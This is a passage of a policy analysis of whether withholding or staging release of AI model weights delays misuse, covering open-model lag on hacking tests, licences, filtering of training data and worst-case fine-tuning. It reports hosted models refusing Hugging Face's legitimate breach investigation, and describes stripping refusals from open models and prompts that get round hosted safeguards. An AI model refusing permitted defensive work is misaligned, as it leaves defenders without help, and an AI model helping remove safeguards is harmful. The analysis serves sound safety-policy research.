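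Patching also does less against a model than against an exploit framework. A Metasploit module is useless once every customer has patched the flaw it exploits, but a model that can find flaws can still look for others. Defenders can look for them too, so the outcome depends on who searches more thoroughly and who acts on the results sooner. Nobody can patch a fake sexual image or quickly stop a new biological virus, so delaying a model's release helps most with software, where people can use the time to fix flaws.

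### Who benefits, and from how much

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A bank customer with a secure browser is safer whether or not anyone else has one, and strong encryption does not enable its user to break into a neighbour's computer. Criminals can hide evidence with it, which makes police work harder, but it gives them no direct way of hurting a victim. This is why the end of the export controls could be a relief for most people. Anyone who argues that governments lost control of encryption and nothing terrible followed is relying on an unusually safe kind of software.

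Exploit frameworks are less reassuring because testers and intruders use the same functions. Face-swap programs have hardly any defensive use. Model weights have many uses, including defence. Stout argues that small open models running locally may be the only affordable way to give billions of devices phishing detection and similar protection, since few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a leading hosted model. This is a strong argument for publishing models good enough to recognise a phishing email, but a weaker one for publishing models that can find new security flaws, because most device owners would never use that ability for defence.

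Weights are also far more general. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists scores on 45 tests, including legal research, spreadsheets, astronomy-style research code and video. Restricting Metasploit would have inconvenienced security testers, but restricting a general model also takes it from lawyers, biologists and accountants. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls open-weight models a key driver of fake sexual images, yet rejects the conclusion that they do more harm than good, because they also support safety research and spread power more widely. It argues that developers and hosts can greatly reduce the abuse without a ban on powerful open models.

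Because models are general, it is also harder to judge whether an attacker could find a substitute, since the attacker needs to replace only one ability, not the whole model. Lambert expects open models to fall further behind closed ones in general but to stay fairly close in writing and running code, partly because public sites such as GitHub offer so much code to learn from. If he is right, withholding a general model might delay its ordinary users longer than it delays hackers.

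### What the encryption precedent supports

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, is one of the fullest comparisons. It covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer calls the history of encryption policy a cautionary tale. By his account, encryption controls cost American software companies sales and damaged trust in the NSA. In 2023 researchers were still finding weak ciphers left by the controls in a radio standard that police and other public safety organisations use. He advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

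That warning has conditions, which people who quote it often leave out. Vermeer applies the lesson of encryption to a future in which AI is both cheap to develop and dangerous. If dangerous AI instead needs large resources and physical equipment that officials can monitor, he looks to nuclear technology. Given the costs above, a frontier model fits the nuclear case today, but a capability that first appeared two years ago may already fit the encryption case. Because a capability can move from the first case to the second, a policy that suits it in its first year may be pointless by its third.

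Vermeer also concludes that the controls "very likely limited" the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users still got it. That agrees with the surveys of web servers. A rule on weights would avoid some of the damage he describes, because withholding a model does not weaken anyone's browser as the export rules did. It would still deny a tool to people who could have used it to find flaws in their own software. His point about lost sales applies much better to weights, because foreign developers already offer what American companies hold back.

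Vermeer's nuclear case is the best historical answer to the claim that spread is inevitable. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens could have built or acquired them, but only ten ever have. The case is less reassuring for weights, because governments succeeded mainly by monitoring things they could count, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. When they relied on secrecy, a leak was permanent, and others could reach the same result through dedicated research anyway. Published weights are like a leaked secret, and chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Vermeer warns that if dangerous models can eventually be made on general-purpose computers, controlling equipment may not work either.

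Restraint also held in genetic engineering. In the 1970s, scientists worried about the risks of combining DNA from different organisms and voluntarily stopped certain experiments. University and industry laboratories observed the pause until a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules. The researchers were a fairly small group and agreed about the danger. In 2023, campaigners proposed a pause in AI research, but developers ignored it, including many who had signed the proposal.

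### Copying, openness and the cases people remember

Stout argues more directly against export controls, writing that they work best on things officials can identify and trace, such as the bulky refrigeration equipment that quantum computers need. Weights have no mass and cost almost nothing to copy. He adds that even controls on physical goods have side effects. After the United States tightened its export rules for China in 2007, Chinese imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

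Stout's argument is convincing about models that are already public, but it does not apply to a model whose weights are still on one company's computers. PGP was easy to copy and replace, whereas a new frontier model is easy to copy only after someone releases or steals its weights. Stout also concedes that export controls can, at best, gain time. People who favour withholding a model are mostly asking for time, so the dispute is about how much they get and whether rivals use that time to become independent.

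*Model Panic*, by the free-market Washington think tank R Street, draws instead on the history of open-source software. The operating system Linux runs over 96% of the million busiest servers, and its openness let many people find and fix its flaws. R Street wants officials to ask whether limiting access to one provider really controls a capability. Its test case is Claude Mythos. Within weeks of the announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel.

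This is good evidence that a skilled team could get part of the way without Mythos. But the firms searched software in which Anthropic had already reported finding flaws, which made their search easier. They are also professionals, whom withholding a model was never likely to delay for long. R Street itself reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to strip the safety controls from the Chinese model GLM 5.2 after its release. They would have had little reason to do so if older models could already do everything they wanted. And although a flaw in Linux stays fixed once people install the patch, the patch doesn't stop a model from finding flaws elsewhere.

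All of these comparisons suffer from selection bias. Encryption, cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and deepfakes are famous because they spread. When a company or government keeps a tool scarce, people write much less about it and rarely cite it as a precedent. Someone who reasons only from well-known cases will therefore conclude that control nearly always fails. The bias could also run the other way, since some tools may have stayed scarce only because hardly anyone wanted them. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so they don't settle the question. A fairer test would list each restriction on the day it began, including the unremarkable ones, and follow every restricted tool for the same number of years.

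## Has staged or restricted release of AI models bought time?

AI developers began withholding models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only its smallest version. Several such restrictions have since ended because the developer released the model as planned, someone leaked it, or a rival released an equivalent, so we can see how long each restriction lasted and how people used the time.

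### GPT-2 and two students

OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, 264 days after announcing the model. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

The company and its partners spent the nine months studying what the model could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the model produced propaganda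 for all four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

Most of this was knowledge about the danger. The main new defence was a program that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. That is too weak to rely on alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The company also acknowledged that publishing the detector helped people who wanted to evade it.

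The two master's students at Brown University released their replica, also with 1.5 billion weights, on 22 August 2019, about eleven weeks before OpenAI finished its staged release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, say that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted code from a similar model called Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as the original. They put the cost of the computing, which Google supplied free, at about $50,000. For anyone content with the replica, OpenAI's staged release therefore delayed access by about six months.

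The students argued that many other people could replicate GPT-2, but few did so publicly. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and none had published a full-size version. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover also kept back their largest models. OpenAI's example seems to have persuaded other developers to hold back for a few months, but one team that disagreed was enough to end the restriction.

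### GPT-3 and LLaMA

GPT-3 was far harder to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and let outsiders use it only through its own service. According to Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months but kept it private. Meta released OPT-175B, which was about as good as GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for it. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that the public still could not freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

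The delay thus lasted seven months for a well-funded rival, about two years for an academic with the right credentials, and longer for anyone who wanted a better model without needing permission.

Keeping GPT-3's weights private worked for so long mostly because hardly anyone could afford to make a similar model, whereas two students had been able to make their own GPT-2 with a donation. Cottier concludes that the main obstacle was the computing needed for training, followed by the shortage of experienced engineers. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for the whole GPT-3 project, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later.

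OpenAI also shortened the delay by publicizing what GPT-3 could do, which Cottier found sped up imitators more than anything else. DeepMind and Google already had the money, staff and data, but they did not know that such models would be so useful. He guesses that if OpenAI had not published its research, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. He also estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by nine, partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays slowed access but did not calculate by how much. A company that withholds its weights but publicizes its results mostly holds back people who could not have trained the model themselves.

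Cottier left leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. A few months later, in early 2023, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan about a week after Meta's limited release. OpenAI had not faced this risk with GPT-3, because its customers could query the model but never received the weights. Meta had to trust every recipient not to share LLaMA's weights. Its smaller versions could also run on a single graphics card, so a leaked copy was useful to many more people than a leaked copy of OPT-175B would have been.

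### How far behind are open models now?

Researchers today usually measure how many months open-weight models trail hosted ones. They give both kinds the same tests, find the earliest hosted model that scored as well as a given open one, and count the time between the two releases.

The most detailed figures on hacking come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert some 20 hours. GLM-5.2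 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, a lag of just under seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open models, so its tests probably understate their abilities slightly. The simulated network has no defenders, and AISI trusts those results less because it has only a few such networks. Commey adds that AISI has not published the individual model results behind the 2025 range, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap narrowed.

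AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and scored how far each model got towards a working exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American companies' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models.

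Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while the ability available to everyone had risen.

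Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. In October 2025 Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, put the average lag at three months. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months for the period since January. Its October 2026 estimate for hacking alone was longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, released by Z.ai in August, matched the scores hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier.

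Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available hosted model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model.

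| Date of estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hacking, AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | General, Epoch AI's index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General, Epoch AI's index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking, AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking, Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
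| December 2026 | General, best open model on Artificial Analysis's index | 3 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind hosted ones differ partly because they use different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four months on an earlier Artificial Analysis index, and up to eight months when measured by how long a task a model can complete by itself. AISI suggests that developers who trail the leaders may train harder for the well-known tests, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. An intrusion is a long task, so the larger figures are probably the better guide to hacking. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking, where it was similar to a hosted model from February 2026, than in general ability, where it was similar to one from December 2025.

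### Why the lag is not the delay

A five-month lag does not mean that keeping weights private protected anyone for five months, because most of these estimates count from the day a hosted model goes on sale, when attackers can buy access too. The group that ran intrusions through Claude Code in 2025 did not wait for an open equivalent, although Anthropic could at least close the group's accounts.

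The measured lag can also start too late, because Raschka's method counts only publicly available models. He notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The lag therefore omits any period in which only chosen defenders have a model. If a developer gives defenders a model two months before selling it to everyone, and an open equivalent appears four months after the sale begins, the measured lag is four months although the defenders had six.

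The lag also depends on every leading company withholding the weights of its best models. If any one of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published those weights in early 2026, the lag would have fallen to almost nothing. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore ask when a rival is likely to release an equivalent model, whatever the average lag has been.

Finally, the leading developers influence how fast others catch up. Kimi K3 was much closer to the American models in general ability than in writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, which would include little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, safeguards on a hosted model slow down its imitators as well as its users. Moonshot has denied copying Claude this way, and it may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. The weakness did not last.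 In October, three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot released a new model, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more of the final stage of training.

### The head start for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has made the most deliberate attempt to use the lag. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to chosen defenders, to help them secure important software. Anthropic kept the weights, so a partner could not leak them as LLaMA's recipients had. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which is Anthropic's own account, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

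The defenders had less than a year. In the same month, OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.5 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, with safeguards, on general sale, although an American export directive soon forced it to withdraw its two strongest models until 1 July. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and at the end of September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" in the hands of malicious users.

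Whether GLM-5.3 closed the window is debatable. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its warning was right and that a competitor is careless. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was level with hosted ones from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. On that view, the window may have lasted until November, when Moonshot published a model that matched Claude Mythos 5. Defenders thus had between four and seven months before the public could download a comparable model.

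They fixed few of the flaws in that time, judging by the public record. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the 5,083 were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers do not always announce repairs promptly and companies may have fixed their own products without an entry in the ledger. The figures also don't show how serious the flaws were. Still, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of protection when maintainers cannot keep up with the reports.

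A finished repair does not protect users until they receive it. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before it sends the update to its 200 million users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such changes and had it work out what each one repaired. For six recent versions of Firefox, the model produced a working attack before the update went out, for about $1,000 in computing each time. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer and steal saved passwords. This was an experiment with one browser, whose code is public, and criminals may not do as well. But it suggests that once a capable open model is available, attackers can use each published repair to find the flaw it fixes, so a project that reports thousands of flaws needs to get updates installed quickly.

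### How much protection could the window give?

Commey's formula for a defender-first window can show roughly what this time was worth, given how fast defenders deploy their protection, how fast adversaries find a substitute, and how long the window lasts.

If adversaries wait for an open model, and this takes 5.5 months on average, their rate is 12/5.5, or about 2.18 a year. The 5.5-month figure is the middle of AISI's range of four to seven months, and of the range for Mythos Preview. If defenders deploy at Commey's baseline rate of 2.5 a year, their chance of finishing first within a one-year window is 2.5/(2.5 + 2.18) × 0.99, or about 0.53. The chance falls to 0.17 if defenders need two years on average. Commey's own baseline, in which adversaries need a little over a year, gave 0.70.

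Kenna Security's repair records are a rough check on which rate is realistic. Organisations took 22 days to install half of the fixes for Google and Microsoft products, and 900 days to install half of those for Linux and SAP. If the rate is constant, as the model assumes, these times correspond to rates of about 11.5 and 0.28 a year.

| Defenders | Rate per year | Average time to deploy | Chance of protection before a substitute, one-year window |
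|---|---|---|---|
| At the pace of Google and Microsoft fixes | 11.5 | 1 month | 0.84 |
| Commey's baseline | 2.5 | 5 months | 0.53 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.17 |
| At the pace of Linux and SAP fixes | 0.28 | 3.6 years | 0.10 |

Kenna measured only how quickly customers installed existing fixes. A project like Glasswing also has to find each flaw and persuade someone to write the fix, so these figures are too optimistic. They still show that the same head start can greatly help someone whose laptop updates itself but do little for a factory running old business software. With adversaries at a rate of 2.18 a year, even an unlimited window would not raise the chance above about 0.53 for defenders at the baseline rate, or 0.19 for slow ones.

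The formula assumes constant rates, so it probably understates how safe the early weeks are. If the substitute arrived exactly 5.5 months after the announcement, the chance would rise to 0.68 for defenders at the baseline rate and 0.20 for slow ones. But sophisticated adversaries may not wait for an open model, which would shorten the window by an amount nobody outside the companies can estimate.

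Moonshot's recent delays between offering a model on its own service and publishing the weights are too short to protect anyone in this way. The delay was eleven days for Kimi K3 and about twelve for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which opened to hosted access in October. At Commey's baseline rate, about 8% of defenders would finish their work in twelve days, and they would have no head start because attackers could use the hosted model too. The delay is more useful to Moonshot, which can watch how people use the model and postpone the weights if something goes badly wrong.

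### What refusals cost Hugging Face

Restricted access can also leave defenders without help in an emergency. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in of July 2026, its staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack, list the traces it had left and find which passwords and access keys the intruders had obtained, but hosted models refused to help. OpenAI later identified the main cause of the break-in as an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards.

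Commey says the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards treated as offensive work. Hugging Face did not name the providers. The team switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence from outside companies.

This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was already public and was four to seven months behind the best hosted models in AISI's tests, so Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work without refusing, not one with the newest abilities. Commey also points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so we do not know how long the refusals delayed the work or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the recovery.

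People drew opposite lessons from the episode. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called this claim overstated. He argued that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That slowness is a reason to delay releasing dangerous models, but it also limits how much a hospital can improve its defenses during the delay.

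Hugging Face took a middle position. It recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that security teams keep an approved model on their own machines for work that hosted models reject. Commey suggests an emergency mode that lets verified responders send live attack material to a hosted model while the provider logs everything. He would also let organisations hold a vetted model privately, without its weights becoming public. Either of his proposals would have met Hugging Face's need in July without giving attackers the same access.

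## Do licences and safeguards restrain the users of open weights?

A developer who publishes model weights can include two restrictions with every copy. A licence sets out what users may do, and safeguards trained into the weights can make the model refuse requests such as help with a cyberattack. However, the developer cannot see whether users obey the licence or have kept the safeguards.

### Three kinds of licence

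| Kind of licence | Examples | What users accept | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss | Keeping the copyright notice, and little else | The developer, against people who drop the notice |
| Community | Meta's Llama models | A list of forbidden uses, plus limits on very large companies | Meta, in California's courts |
| Responsible-use (often called RAIL) | BLOOM, Stable Diffusion | A list of forbidden uses, which anyone who shares an altered version must pass on | The developer, and perhaps people who share altered versions, against their own users |

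A permissive licence has no rules about use, so committing fraud with a model doesn't break it. Fraud is still a crime, so a ban on fraud in the other two kinds of licence adds little to what the police can already do. Use rules matter more where no law applies, as is usually the case when a foreign army adapts a chatbot.

To enforce a licence's restrictions, a developer has to find out who broke them and have a legal basis for a claim. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program calculates the numbers rather than a human author choosing them. If copyright does not apply, a licence works only as a contract, which binds only the people who accepted it. Someone who got the file from a friend or a file-sharing network may have accepted nothing. Victims of misuse generally can't sue under the licence because they are not parties to it.

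Even a developer who wins a lawsuit over its licence has a poor remedy. Llama's licence lets Meta end a user's rights and demand that the user delete the model, but Meta cannot check that every copy is gone. The original Stable Diffusion licence reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer had no way to do this on a stranger's computer. That licence also forbade using the model to harass people, which the makers of sexual deepfakes ignored. The model-sharing site Civitai eventually changed its rules under pressure from payment processors and lawmakers.

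### Llama and the Chinese army

In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known breach of a use rule. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the army's Academy of Military Science, had described a tool called ChatBIT in a paper that June. They built it by further training an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, and intended it for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's rules forbade military use and espionage.

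Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered beside China's own spending on AI. It announced no lawsuit, and one would probably have achieved little, since a California court cannot make a Chinese military institute delete a file.

Within days Meta announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security work, which its rules had also forbidden until then. So the ban on military use had restrained American contractors, who have lawyers and could lose contracts, but not the Chinese army's researchers. The export controls on encryption were uneven in much the same way.

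The breach of Meta's licence probably gave the Chinese army little. ChatBIT's training set was small, and Chinese companies have since published stronger models under licences that do not mention military use. Researchers at the academy could now use those models and comply with Meta's licence.

No developer appears to have sued anyone in 2025 or 2026 for breaking a use rule on downloaded weights. Companies have taken legal action over other things. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the files or helped people download them. The notices affected those sites but not the people who already had the model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen access keys to make forbidden pictures with an image generator on Microsoft's servers, and it named four members early the next year. Microsoft could trace them because their requests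 passed through its computers.

Developers still use licences. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence, and the model's successor also has its own licence, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows. Such terms can restrain a cloud company that sells access to the model, because the company can be identified, found and sued for damages. They do much less to restrain an anonymous intruder, who has already decided to break more serious laws.

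### Removing refusals

After a model has learned most of what it knows, its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This training changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so someone who has the file can remove the refusals and keep the abilities. Removing them used to take time and expertise. People with ordinary laptops can now do it, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report.

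Most people don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can download a version that someone else has altered. WYSU counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched more broadly and found 8,608 repositories whose names or descriptions suggested that the maker had weakened the safeguards. More than half held files in a format designed for home computers.

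Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025, so the 8,608 models Sokhansanj counted would be about 0.4% of them. Roughly half of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which must have caught some harmless models. Download figures do not give the number of users, because Hugging Face counts a person again each time they fetch the file.

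The more useful result comes from his test of 20 altered models on unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or instructions for a crime. The original models complied with 19.2% of requests on average and the altered ones with 80.0%. Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion, so a user may not need expensive hardware to get a compliant model. The test measured only compliance, and a small model that complies with a request for malicious software may still write it badly.

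The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a 2026 pilot in which testers asked open and hosted models about terrorism. The altered open models had almost no guardrails left. The Center argues that a developer can at least test and improve guardrails from one release to the next, but nobody can observe how much a model helps a terrorist until the guardrails have failed.

Some open models come with safeguards so weak that users hardly need to remove them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, The Next Web reported. British and American testers likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Both models were tested as their developers supplied them, so whether safeguards survive a download matters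 less in these two cases.

Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. The Next Web also reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably got round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies hosting these models can at least block such a prompt once they learn of it.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with material about dual-use biology removed. They flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list. The strict version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version, used for the last part of the training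 text, passed them to a small program trained on expert-labelled examples to tell risky biology from the ordinary kind. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering training data with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model can score 46% on the full test by always picking the longest answer, while blind guessing among the four answers would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in another version showed the model one answer at a time. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

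Researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better, and were the most resistant in all but one of the comparisons.

Retraining for innocent purposes matters too, because companies often adapt open models to their own work. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, a leading safeguard of the usual kind, added after the main training, quickly stopped working. Models trained from the start on data with the dangerous material filtered out showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. A business that adapts an open model for customer service could therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to or noticing, unless the developer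 had left the dangerous material out of the original training data.

The method has a large gap. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model. That is reassuring about a small model that answers one question at a time, but less so about a model that can explain the document to a beginner and plan the next step.

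The experiment was also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and each attempt to restore the knowledge ran for about 17 hours on two chips, far less computing than a determined government would use.

### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Moonshot tried something similar on a frontier model. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

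Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on all the data, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open models on the same test.

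| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier. Attackers could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the weakened one, so a filter delays hardly anyone when only one developer uses it and its rivals don't.

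O'Brien and colleagues probably got a different result because they tested knowledge of facts, and a model that has never read a fact usually cannot produce it. Writing an exploit depends mostly on understanding how programs work, which a model learns from ordinary code that Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep. Even in biology, OpenAI got a weak result when it cut several datasets roughly in half while training gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as a similar hosted model trained on the full amount, so reducing the material seems to do much less than removing it.

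AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability. According to Maier, the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than hosted models that had been on sale for at least three months. This is a real restraint, and few other developers have made one public. But the limit rises whenever a hosted competitor improves, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws that the last generation of models could find.

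Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, especially old programs that nobody reviews. If so, the filter also hampers defenders, who get the same 81% model as everyone else. The developer of a hosted model could give the full version to vetted security teams. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for biology, in which the provider keeps specialised knowledge out of the model and lets trusted users connect it to a specialised database.

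### Testing the worst case before release

Filtering reduces what an attacker can get from a model. A developer can also try to measure what remains, on the assumption that someone will remove the refusals and then train the model for harm. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the larger model: whether attackers could train it to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

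OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has technical skill, strong software for training models and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticises developers for often leaving such assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. OpenAI's study is a good example of how to avoid this problem.

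The researchers made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and was as capable as the original. They trained one copy further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the altered model scored lower than o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, on three of the company's four tests and beat it by one point on the other. On further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model.

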